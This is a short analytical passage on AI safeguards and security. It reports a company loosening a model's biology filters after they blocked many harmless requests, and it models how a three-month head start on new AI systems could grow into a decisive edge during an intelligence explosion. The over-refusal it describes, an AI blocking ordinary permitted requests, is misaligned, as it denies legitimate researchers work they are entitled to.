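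Safeguards can hinder this work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company continued to block risky work in virology and toxicology. A looser filter helps vaccine researchers but also anyone it wrongly lets through, so it could raise or lower total risk.

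Giving defenders early access to new AI systems might protect people better during an intelligence explosion than before one. Suppose defenders always get a new system three months before attackers do. If capability follows the hyperbola that blows up after 16.65 months, the defenders' systems are about 1.7 times as good as the attackers' at the start. By the time the attackers' systems reach ten times their starting capability, that ratio has grown to 4.5. But software companies and hospitals would still have to install the fixes within the same three months, and they don't work faster as the AI improves.

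The calculation is the same for anyone three months ahead, including a government that wants to attack. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, which would weaken the checks between and within countries.
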